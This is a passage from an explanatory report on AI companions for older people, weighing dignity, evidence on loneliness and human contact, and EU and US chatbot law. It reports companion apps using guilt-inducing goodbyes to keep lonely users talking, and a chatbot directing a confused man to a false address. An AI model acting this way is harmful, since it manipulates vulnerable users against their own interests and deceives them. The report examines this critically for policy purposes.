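Appeals to dignity can be used to override people's own choices. Clubs in France used to stage dwarf-throwing, in which customers threw a man with dwarfism for entertainment. The Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, held that the practice violated human dignity and that the authorities could ban it. Manuel Wackenheim, one of the men thrown, protested that he took part freely and that the work gave him a monthly wage and a professional life. The court answered that he had compromised his own dignity by letting others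 use him as a projectile. If the state may protect people's dignity against their own wishes, it could take away Ruth's robot on the same ground.

Defenders can also appeal to the "dignity of risk", a phrase that the American writer Robert Perske made popular in 1972. He was writing about people with intellectual disabilities, whose carers often shielded them from every danger. He argued that such protection demeans people, because ordinary life involves risk and nobody can grow without taking some. An older woman may know that she could become too fond of a robot, or look foolish, and decide that the company is worth the risk, as she might when remarrying or getting a dog.

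Perske's defence covers only risks that a person can understand and accept. Ruth can accept the risk of growing attached to a machine, but she cannot accept the risk of a training method that the company has never told her about. She also has little choice if the robot is the only thing on offer.

Another argument is that machines can spare people shame. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, observe that adults normally use the toilet, wash and dress alone, and that this is part of their self-respect. Someone who needs help with these tasks may find another person's presence humiliating, but a machine's no worse than using a tool. The paper also quotes Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson, who think robots could relieve the "awkwardness, and sense of dependence" of asking other people for help.

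Human care can be abusive or impersonal. Sharkey describes Maria Worroll, a care home resident with Alzheimer's disease, whose daughter hid a camera in her room. It recorded staff washing her without a word, handling her roughly and slapping her. A man with dementia had 106 different carers in the last year of his life. A machine would not have slapped Worroll, and it could have remembered the man's name. But Sharkey argues that robots are not a remedy for abuse, because they lack compassion as well as the worst of human behaviour.

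Felber and colleagues would give robots the tasks that people prefer to do in private, and leave meals, hairdressing and medical examinations to human carers, because contact with other people is part of being human. This distinction helps companion makers less than it first appears, since it makes a machine that washes people easier to justify than a robot that chats. But conversation can also involve shame. A man who has asked his daughter three times what day it is may prefer to ask a robot the fourth time. Someone who feels that she rings her friends too often may be glad of a listener she cannot burden.

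### What older people feared for their dignity

*Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company* (Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews on this question with 16 people aged 65 to 89 who lived alone in an Australian city, ten of them widowed. The researchers visited them at home, asked about the company they liked, and showed them roughly minute-long videos of three robots. These were ElliQ, Vector (a toy-like vehicle with blinking green eyes) and Biscuit (a furry dog that wags its tail).

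Several people found the robots condescending. They objected most to Vector, which looked like a child's toy, and a 74-year-old widow whom the researchers call Stephanie said such things were "kind of patronizing". They also disliked having to behave as though a machine had feelings. Gwen, 89, had avoided false small talk all her life and disliked the robot dog because she would have to pretend with it. But none of them objected that a robot might deceive them about having feelings, and one thought it unlikely that anyone without dementia would be deceived.

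The defence that users knowingly take part in make-believe may clear the designer of deception, but some of the people interviewed thought the make-believe itself undignified. Encouraging them to play along could add to the indignity.

Other fears concerned independence. Participants described ElliQ as intrusive or nagging, and Brianne, who was 74, said that if it kept telling her what to do she "might want to get an axe". Some worried that they would lose abilities they no longer used. Using a robot meant to help people stay at home could also be taken as evidence that they should leave. Carmen, who was 82, half-jokingly imagined a visitor finding her talking to it, deciding that she was losing her mind and concluding that it was time for her to move out of her home.

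Stephanie was visibly angry at the thought "that people would think of older people like that". Coghlan and colleagues infer that someone may feel patronised both personally and as a member of an age group, and may think the robots demean older people who enjoy them. This is close to Sparrow's objection, and it comes from one of the people the objection is about.

Others disagreed. Sarah, 66, called ElliQ "fantastic" and said she would buy one. Beth, an 80-year-old widow who described herself as very lonely, often sat in her wheelchair in the front yard hoping that passers-by would stop to talk. She liked the idea of ElliQ's chatter because it would break the day's silence. Many people warmed to Biscuit, the robot dog, partly because they could be in charge of it. Some who liked it still thought it sad for people in care homes to have one.

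Participants watched advertisements or friendly news coverage of the robots but never used them, so their views were first impressions. All 16 could look after themselves with little help, and people who need more help may judge differently. The interviews also predate companions built on large language models, which may seem less like toys and more like another person in the room, something some participants would have welcomed and others would have hated.

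Coghlan and colleagues suggest that a companion should help people keep their abilities instead of doing tasks for them. It might remind someone about a pill only when she has forgotten it, and offer her ways to remember next time. They also use relational autonomy, which means making one's own decisions with the support one wants. On this view, the same reminder can strengthen one person's control over her life and weaken another's, so a company cannot assume that its prompts are empowering.

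### Where the two sides part

Critics and defenders agree more than their slogans suggest, and hardly anyone defends leaving an old person alone with a machine. Felber and colleagues want robots to assist human carers without replacing them. In *Heartstrings and Hardware*, Abbasian and Ashar take the same position on Lovot, a soft, wide-eyed robot for care homes, which they welcome as an addition to human warmth.

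Critics and defenders of companion technology disagree first about whether a person can suffer an indignity she does not feel. Sparrow thinks she can, and anyone who objects to baby talk that the listener enjoys must think so too. Defenders tend to treat dignity as something for the person herself to judge. Residents interviewed for *Exploring perceptions of dignity among older adults living in nursing homes* gave answers that support both views. They described real dignity as something they felt inside, but also said it depended on other people's respect.

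The two sides also compare the companion with different alternatives, critics with the visit Ruth ought to have and defenders with the time she would otherwise spend alone. Each comparison suits a different decision. An official drawing up next year's care budget can still pay for visits, so the first comparison is the right one for her. Ruth's niece, who lives abroad and cannot change the budget, may reasonably use the second when deciding whether to give Ruth a companion for her birthday.

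Finally, they differ over how far to trust a preference formed in isolation. One could test such a preference by offering a lonely person regular human company along with the robot and seeing what she chooses. If she still wanted the robot, critics could no longer say that she had settled for it. If she stopped using it, her earlier contentment would look more like resignation.

Once Ruth has lost her visits and grown fond of the robot, taking it away would not bring the carer back. Sparrow's argument gives the county a reason to restore the visits, and the argument from choice gives the county a reason to let her keep the robot when the visits resume.

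## Do companions relieve loneliness, or do they displace human contact?

If a robot makes Ruth, the hypothetical widow, less lonely, that may excuse some illusion. If she half believes that the robot is pleased to see her, and eats and sleeps better for it, she has lost little. But if her sister rings less often because the robot is there, Ruth loses some of the real affection that the robot imitates, and she might be too contented to notice. Most arguments for and against companions depend on how they affect people's social lives, though Sparrow's argument from disrespect does not.

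### What a good test needs

A convincing trial would recruit older people, because results from students who live among classmates may not apply to a housebound widow. It would have a control group, since lonely people often improve with time regardless of treatment. Ideally the control group would get something comparable, such as a switched-off robot or a regular phone call, so that researchers could separate the companion's effect from that of attention and novelty. The trial would run for many months, long enough for the novelty to fade and for any changes in family habits to appear. It would also measure loneliness and human contact separately, since a companion could reduce both.

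Researchers usually measure loneliness with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. Scores on the full version run from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning greater loneliness. Every trial so far falls short of the ideal in at least one way, and most do in several.

### Trials with older people

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports the trial closest to how a lonely person might use a companion at home. The researchers randomly assigned 73 lonely people aged 65 and over, who lived alone in and around Tokyo, to either four weeks with a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, or no robot. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and all but four were women. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it. The difference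 of 3.1 points had a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.9, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to fairly large. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful.

However, trained operators wrote the robot's sympathetic replies to users' voice messages, working in shifts around the clock. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. The trial therefore shows that kind words from a robot can ease loneliness a little, but not that words written by software would do the same.

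Combining trials has not settled whether companions relieve loneliness. In *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) pooled eight randomised trials with 611 participants, lasting two to twelve weeks. Only three of the trials, with about 200 people in total, measured loneliness. In those three combined, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, a substantial effect if reliable. But the confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, which is compatible with an enormous benefit or serious harm. The effect was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to conclude that companions don't work.

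The result for depression was clearer. It improved slightly, by 0.25 standard deviations across seven trials. But some of those trials tested memory and thinking exercises, and Gou and colleagues found more consistent effects from such training than from companionship.

An earlier review, *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reached a more hopeful conclusion. Six of the nine studies it covered reported significantly less loneliness, and social robots did especially well. But counting successful studies doesn't measure how large the effects were, and three of the nine had no control group. The studies averaged 32 participants, none lasted longer than three months, and six took place entirely in long-term care homes. Some excluded severely lonely people, the group agencies most want the products to help.

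The largest trial of the robot seal Paro shows why the choice of control group matters. In the trial, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, some spent the same time with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off, and the rest had their usual care. The trial did not measure loneliness, but in video recordings, residents given Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had usual care. Paro's only clear advantage over the switched-off version was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. Without the switched-off version, the researchers might have credited the electronics with benefits that came largely from having something soft to hold.

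Smaller studies of Paro found that it reduced loneliness. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* describes a New Zealand trial in which 17 residents spent two hours a week with the robot for 12 weeks while 17 others did crafts, watched films or played bingo. The Paro group became less lonely, though its quality of life did not improve. Murayama and Takase used the 7-point figure from this trial to plan their own, and their much smaller result suggests that the figure may have been too high.

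*Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* reports an unusually long study, in which 30 residents had occasional sessions with either Paro or a stuffed lion over 18 months. Residents talked more to Paro than to the lion and reportedly felt less lonely with it. But both groups interacted more with staff, so a stuffed toy can evidently give people something to talk about too.

*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week Paro programme in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more than those worse affected. A robot may therefore be least helpful to the residents whom staff find hardest to comfort.

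### Experiments with younger adults

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can relieve loneliness comes from Julian De Freitas, who also led the experiments on manipulative goodbyes. In one of six studies in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), participants spent 15 minutes on one of five activities and rated their loneliness before and after:

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
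|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to an AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness by about a quarter of a standard deviation, as did talking to another person. The change after watching YouTube was too small to be statistically significant. In another study, a chatbot also reduced loneliness over a week of daily conversations.

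These results bear on Sparrow's claim that the comfort a robot gives depends on a mistaken belief, conscious or not, that it cares. The people in the first row felt less lonely even though they knew they were talking to a machine. De Freitas and colleagues found that the chatbot helped mainly by making people feel heard, which may not require any belief about what the chatbot is.

However, the experiment is a poor guide to life with a companion. The participants were 41 on average, and the "other person" was a stranger recruited through the same website rather than a friend. Sitting alone with no distractions made people lonelier, so comparing the chatbot with doing nothing exaggerates its benefit. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding one question, though the results held when they included them.

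SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a longer trial, led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia, with nearly 300 first-year students. For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with a companion chatbot built to be warm and attentive, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student may also offer things no chatbot could, such as introductions to other friends, but that is a reason to value human contact rather than a flaw in the trial.

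### Why a link between heavy use and loneliness does not show the cause

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults, whose average age was 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. After the researchers allowed for time spent using the chatbot, loneliness and socialising with other people both fell slightly over the month. Every participant had a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial therefore doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely, although it is often cited as proof that they do.

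In a month-long experiment, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely (a regression coefficient of 0.03), and they socialised less (−0.05). Average use was about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. The experiment randomly assigned the kind of chatbot but not how long people used it, so longer use may not have caused these differences. Loneliness could lead to heavy use, heavy use could deepen loneliness, or an event such as a close friend moving away could increase both.

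*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), a Stanford study of Character.AI users, has the same limitation, since only 6.8% of the 1,131 Americans it surveyed were over 50. Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.48) on a measure that included loneliness. The gap was wider among those who used them more intensively or confided in them more. Yet intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, which suggests that the purpose of use matters more than the amount.

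Zhang and colleagues also found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. This companionship did not seem to make up for the well-being that usually goes with having more close relationships. The researchers state that a survey taken at one time cannot establish cause. Stanford University (2026) was less careful in its announcement, writing that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse".

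A survey of older people found, by contrast, that those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, questioned 427 people aged 60 and over in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, 168 of whom had used AI for company in the previous three months. Users had fewer friends and relatives to turn to, but their loneliness was about 1.2 points lower on a scale from 3 to 9 after adjustment for differences such as health, income and recent bereavement. The gap was about 1.6 points among people with relatively few human contacts and 0.7 among those with many.

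Neither survey refutes the other. Companion chatbots may affect a 70-year-old in Guangzhou differently from a 25-year-old in Ohio, or different kinds of people may use them in the two places. Older people who found a chatbot useless may have stopped using it before the survey, which would then count only the satisfied ones as users. Chen and colleagues recruited through community health centres, so they may also have missed the most isolated people.

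Among the Guangzhou users, those who depended more on the AI were lonelier. Each extra point on a five-point dependence scale was associated with about 0.75 more points of loneliness. The scale measured dependence by whether people found it hard to stop talking to the AI or became upset when it was unavailable. How often someone used the AI had no clear link with loneliness once the researchers took dependence into account. A company or agency looking for users in trouble may therefore find distress during outages a better warning than minutes of use. Such distress would not show whether dependence caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

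Studies that follow the same people over time help to show which change comes first. *Do AI Companions Make Loneliness Worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on a commercial wellness site, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. The two may reinforce each other, though some other change in people's lives could drive both.

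### Did ElliQ cut loneliness by 95%?

In August 2023 New York's Office for the Aging and ElliQ's maker announced a far more impressive result in a joint press release, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics, 2023). ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023), a trade body's account, described a year-long pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers.

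The 95% figure cannot describe the experience of 800 users. In late September, almost two months after the announcement, Fortune reported that just over 300 people had received a robot and that the office planned to distribute 834 robots.

It is also unclear what fell by 95%. Suppose that 100 users begin with an average score of 50 on the full UCLA scale, where the lowest possible score is 20. If 95 of them improve by one point and the other five do not change, 95% of users are less lonely, but the average falls by less than one point. If instead loneliness fell by 95%, the average would drop to 21.5, and almost nobody would feel lonely. That would be about nine times the effect in the Japanese trial, where people wrote the robot's replies. The figure much more plausibly means that about 95% of the users who answered a survey reported some improvement.

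In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024), Intuition Robotics asked what the 95% reduction in loneliness meant "exactly", and answered that people used ElliQ more than 30 times a day and that 75% of interactions related to their well-being. These figures measure engagement, and a person may use a robot 30 times a day because she is still lonely.

Even on the modest reading, the figure is not proof that ElliQ caused the improvement, because there was no control group. Caseworkers are likely to suggest a companion when someone is at a low point, such as after a death, and many people feel better some months later anyway. In the Japanese trial, loneliness fell slightly even among those who had no robot. People may also give generous answers about a free device when the agency that supplied it is asking.

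Leaving out people who give up can inflate the result further. For example, 100 people might receive a robot, and 40 of them might put it in a cupboard, send it back or ignore the survey. If 57 of the remaining 60 say they feel less lonely, the agency can truthfully report that 95% of respondents improved, but only 57% of the people who received a robot are known to have benefited. A sound evaluation would count everyone who was offered a robot, including those who sent it back.

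### Do companions displace people?

The most direct evidence of displacement comes from an experiment in which people stopped using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (a coefficient of −0.10). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI.

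These people mostly used ChatGPT for work and other practical tasks, not for company. Without it, they asked other people for help instead. If the same thing happens in old age, a companion could displace human contact just by being useful. Ruth might once have asked a neighbour to explain a letter from the county and stayed for coffee. If her robot explains the letter, she keeps her independence but misses that time with her neighbour.

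The experiment shows that AI can displace human contact when other people are available, but the result does not apply directly to a housebound person. The participants had colleagues and friends they could turn to, but she may find nobody to ask if she gives up her AI companion.

Trials with older people have not found that companions displace human contact, but they could easily have missed such an effect. Murayama and Takase asked participants how often they met and telephoned friends and relatives, and found no significant change. Some participants nevertheless wrote that the robot had led them to talk to other people more. The trial had 68 participants and lasted four weeks, so it could not rule out a modest change. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone. Those with a care robot improved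 on measures of both loneliness and social isolation compared with a control group.

A companion may increase human contact if it is designed to connect the user with other people. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study that gave Amazon Echo voice assistants to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Loneliness fell a little over three months, and fell more among those whose device had a screen for video calls. The lead researcher recalled that one participant, Richard, called his niece and his face lit up because he had not seen her for so long.

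If relatives visit less because they assume the robot is company enough, the change could take a year or more to show, far longer than most trials have lasted. Trials also cannot detect the effect of a county cutting its visiting service because it has bought robots, since the control group would lose visits too. To detect such changes, researchers would have to compare the number of visits in counties that buy companions with the number in similar counties that do not.

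### Is a companion better than nothing?

Sparrow holds that a person's welfare includes more than how happy she feels, so he would not be surprised if a robot eased people's loneliness without bringing them more company. In the Japanese results, participants felt less lonely but had no more contact with friends and family than before. Their isolation matters even if they feel better, because research links isolation as well as loneliness with earlier death, and a robot cannot help with tasks such as carrying shopping upstairs. When Dorothy Elicati, the New York widow who feels cared for by ElliQ, fell in her TV room, the robot heard her and rang a neighbour and then her daughter in another state, which it could do only because she had people to ring.

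Relieving loneliness might also make isolation worse. De Freitas and colleagues note that loneliness pushes people to look for company, and a companion that dulls it could weaken that motivation. But long-term loneliness also makes people expect rejection, which keeps them at home. A little relief might help someone in that condition feel able to go back to the bingo club. Which effect is stronger probably varies from person to person, and the existing trials are too short to tell.

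Defenders reply that for many users the alternative is no company at all. The neuroscientist Allison Sekuler, interviewed for *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (Desai, 2026), accepts that AI is an imperfect substitute for human company but thinks it can supplement human connection and help people who live alone. Elicati told Fortune that with ElliQ there, "I have somebody to talk to," and she seriously wonders whether she would have got through the months after her husband's death without it.

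This is a strong argument for letting Elicati keep her robot, and the trial evidence modestly supports it. It is a weaker argument for public spending on AI companions, because an agency could pay for human contact instead. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme in which trained callers rang people two to five times a week for about ten minutes, and loneliness fell. For the Canadian students, texting with a stranger was enough. Neither remedy requires a professional carer or depends on people being mistaken about who they are talking to.

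Human callers also cost money, take holidays and aren't available in the middle of the night, so a companion might still be useful alongside them. An agency could test this by offering some people the calls, some the robot and some both, and following everyone for a year, including those who gave up. The agency would have good reason to provide both if the robot helped at hours when no one could ring, but would do better to hire more callers if the robot added nothing to the calls.

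## What does the law forbid, and does it protect older users?

The law gives older people little protection against a companion that manipulates them without causing serious, provable harm. The European Union bans manipulative AI only when significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. In the United States, a growing number of states require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but most of their rules against manipulation protect only minors. A Senate bill would extend such rules to adults, but it had not left committee by the end of August 2026.

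### The EU's two bans

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits a short list of practices in Article 5. These bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities must assess each case on its own facts, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Two of the bans could apply to a companion. A regulator has to establish every element of at least one of them:

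| Element | Manipulation, Article 5(1)(a) | Exploiting vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Material distortion |
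| Decision | One that the person would not otherwise have taken | No separate requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or another person |

Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. But the word "purposefully" in the first ban may give companies a defence, because training can produce a guilt-inducing line that no employee wrote. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* weaken that defence, although they do not bind the courts. Under the guidelines, providers should not market a system that is "reasonably likely to behave" in a prohibited way, and should build in safeguards against harm they can foresee. One of the examples is a general-purpose chatbot that uses manipulative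 and deceptive techniques. A company that rewards its companion for getting replies from lonely people could hardly call guilt-inducing lines unforeseeable, especially since the Harvard team published its audit of such lines in 2025.

### A guilt-laden goodbye to a man of 80

Henri is a hypothetical 80-year-old who lives alone in Lyon and sees few people. When he says goodnight to his companion app, it answers that it will sit alone in the dark until he returns, and he usually stays a little longer.

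The reply is probably a deceptive technique, because the software will not sit anywhere or feel alone. It is less clear that the reply exploits a vulnerability covered by the second ban. Being 80 is not a weakness in itself, so a regulator would have to identify what the app exploited about Henri's age, disability or social situation. The Act does not list loneliness, though a regulator might argue that severe isolation is a "specific social situation". If Henri had dementia, the case would be much easier to make because the ban covers disability.

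Henri had decided to go to bed but stayed on the app, so it changed what he did. Whether it distorted his behaviour "materially" is open to argument.

The case would most likely fail on harm. In the Harvard experiment, the tactic most like the one used on Henri was the emotional neglect reply, which kept people in the chat about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If it had the same effect on Henri every night for a year, he would lose about 2.6 hours. A million users like him would together lose 2.6 million hours, but a regulator would not readily call any one user's loss significant harm.

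The case becomes stronger if the pleas keep Henri awake every night or lead him to turn down his daughter's invitations. Under the Act's introductory recitals, harm can build up over time and need not be intended. The regulator would still have to show that the app caused the harm, and Henri's insomnia or his distance from his daughter might have begun earlier. The first ban also mentions harm to a group, which gives a regulator some basis for adding up small harms to many people, but the second ban, which is meant for vulnerable people, does not mention group harm.

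Meta's chatbot invited Thongbue Wongbandue, a confused man, to a false address. Such an invitation would be a much better candidate for prohibition, because serious physical harm is a foreseeable result of the journey.

Henri, his daughter or anyone else with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls enforcement "highly fragmented and decentralized". If Henri's daughter installed the app for him, she would have no duties under the Act, which exempts purely personal use. A care home that gave the app to residents would have to avoid using it in a prohibited way.

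Consumer law may offer Henri a better chance. The European Commission points out that a practice the AI Act permits can still break other EU law, including the directive on unfair commercial practices. That directive does not require significant harm, but it does require an effect on the consumer's economic behaviour, such as a decision to keep paying for the app.

### The EU duty to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed other parts of the Act that year, but Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains that they deferred only certain obligations in Article 50. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes, for example, that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to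 start marking AI-generated content.

A provider can omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the system is AI. Otherwise the provider must give it to the user by the first interaction, and Article 50 sets no schedule for repeating it. According to one of the Act's recitals, providers should take account of age and disability when they intend a system for vulnerable groups. A maker of companions for people with dementia should therefore do more than display one line of text on the first day, but the Act does not specify how much more.

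Article 50 also requires organisations that use systems to infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, to inform the people exposed to them. A care home whose robot judged residents' moods from their voices would therefore have to tell the residents. This partly meets Danaher's demand that companions not conceal what they can do.

### New York, California and the states that followed

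Five American states passed laws on chatbots in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). New York and California wrote theirs specifically for companions:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up personal conversation | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations |
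| AI notice for adults | At the start of use, though once a day is enough, and every three hours if the conversation continues | If a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human |
| Response to a crisis | A protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm | A protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm |
| Protections only for minors | None | Reminders every three hours that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break, and measures against sexual content |

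ElliQ remembers its users and asks how they slept, so it appears to fit New York's definition of an AI companion. The law exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. ChatGPT might be exempt on that ground, even though it is the chatbot people most often use for company.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns businesses that such laws expose them to damages and class actions. An adult in California may never be notified that a companion is a machine if that would be obvious to a "reasonable person". The lack of notice matters little to a user who already knows, but a user with dementia may be misled.

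Many more states acted in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) had counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November. An August edition of the tracker, compiled by Gluck and Fryc (2026), lists new laws in ten states. Six of them (Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island and Washington) followed New York in requiring an AI notice every three hours for users of all ages. The other four (Hawaii, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon), like California, set a regular schedule of reminders only for minors.

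Some of the new laws also cover products that were not designed as companions. In *Chatbot laws* (2026), Eichen and Leong explain that the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to conversational AI for the general public.

Eichen and Leong found that all the laws they compared give every user a notice and some protection in a crisis, and that minors also get more frequent notices and protection from certain manipulative tactics and human-like behaviour. Gluck and Fryc record bans in such laws on discouraging breaks and on simulating loneliness or distress. A companion that pleads with a user not to leave may therefore break a state's chatbot law if the user is 17, but usually not if the user is 80.

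Crisis protocols do not close this gap, because they respond only to dangers that a user expresses, such as thoughts of suicide. They do not help someone who is cheerful but has gradually stopped ringing her friends. General consumer protection law still applies to adults, but a regulator would have to show that a companion's pleading when a user says goodbye was unfair or deceptive under rules written long before AI companions existed.

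### What Congress has considered

Federal interest in older users began with companionship in November 2025, when Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona asked the Senate Special Committee on Aging for a hearing on chatbots and AI companions. Kelly's letter (2025) cited a 75-year-old widow who talked to a chatbot for up to five hours a day and could go "weeks on end" without speaking to another person. He wanted the committee to discuss how AI could ease loneliness without making it worse.

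In February 2026 the committee's chairman, Rick Scott, and its senior Democrat, Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, about its inquiry into AI companions. The FTC had opened the inquiry in September 2025, mainly out of concern for children and teenagers. It ordered companies to report on several groups of younger users but put everyone aged 25 or over into one category. A company could therefore report that few adults had come to harm even if most of those harmed were over 80. Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the agency to look specifically at older and disabled people and requested a briefing by 27 February.

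Kelly and Scott introduced the *Aging with Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. It would have the National Institute on Aging commission a study costing up to $2 million from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The bill would place no duties on companies. The study would cover delusions, excessive use and whether AI supplements or replaces human contact. It could fill some gaps in the evidence, but the report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, which leaves little time to observe slow changes in how often families visit. AARP and the National Council on Aging support the bill, according to Kelly's office in *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Study How AI Tools Impact Older Americans*.

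The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026*, which Kelly and Senator Jim Justice introduced on 23 July, would regulate companies directly. It covers chatbots that produce open-ended replies, including those in voice devices, so it would apply to a talking robot but not to a mechanical cat. A chatbot would have to disclose that it is AI at the start of every conversation and at "reasonably regular intervals" in long ones. Companies would also have to take reasonable steps to prevent deceptive or manipulative design that does any of the following:

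- encourages excessive reliance or prolonged use
- takes advantage of age-related cognitive limitations or impairments
- discourages users from seeking help from family, carers or professionals
- encourages users to put the chatbot before real relationships or activities
- persistently urges them to continue after they have tried to leave
- uses emotionally coercive language intended to create guilt, distress or fear about leaving

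The bill expressly allows chatbots that reduce loneliness or provide "benign companionship".

If Henri lived in Ohio, this bill would help him far more than the EU's bans, because nobody would have to prove that the goodbye had harmed him. But a company could argue that it never intended the guilt, since the line emerged from training. The regulator could then rely on the rule against persistent urging only if the app kept pressing him. The curiosity hook, which held people longest in the Harvard experiment, creates no guilt and may be one polite sentence, so to stop it the regulator would have to show that it was manipulative and encouraged excessive reliance or prolonged use.

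A less prominent clause in the bill might do more to prevent manipulation. It would let companies train a model on a user's information only with that person's specific consent, which they could not infer from continued use. The request would have to be separate and in plain language, with refusing as easy as agreeing. A company that wanted to reward its companion for getting replies from Henri would first have to ask him. But the bill would not require the company to explain which replies it would reward, and someone with failing memory might agree without understanding the request.

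The bill would also require a chatbot that gives personal advice on medical care, wills, guardianship or money to warn the user that it is not a licensed professional and that they should check with someone they trust. The warning would be useful to a widow about to change her will, but if her companion repeated it whenever she asked about her pills, she might learn to ignore it.

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the bill's rules, with penalties of up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation. A company would usually get 60 days to correct a first violation without paying a civil penalty. The exceptions are intentional deception, a substantial risk of imminent harm and repeated or ongoing violations. The bill gives users no new right to sue.

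At the end of August, LegiScan's page on the bill (2026) showed no action after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. The study bill went to the Senate's health committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Bills about children have moved faster. In May, a Senate committee sent the full Senate a bill requiring chatbots to verify users' ages. In August, Gluck and Fryc listed three federal chatbot bills that had passed a committee or a chamber, none of them about older people.

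### Letters to companies and a hearing about fraud

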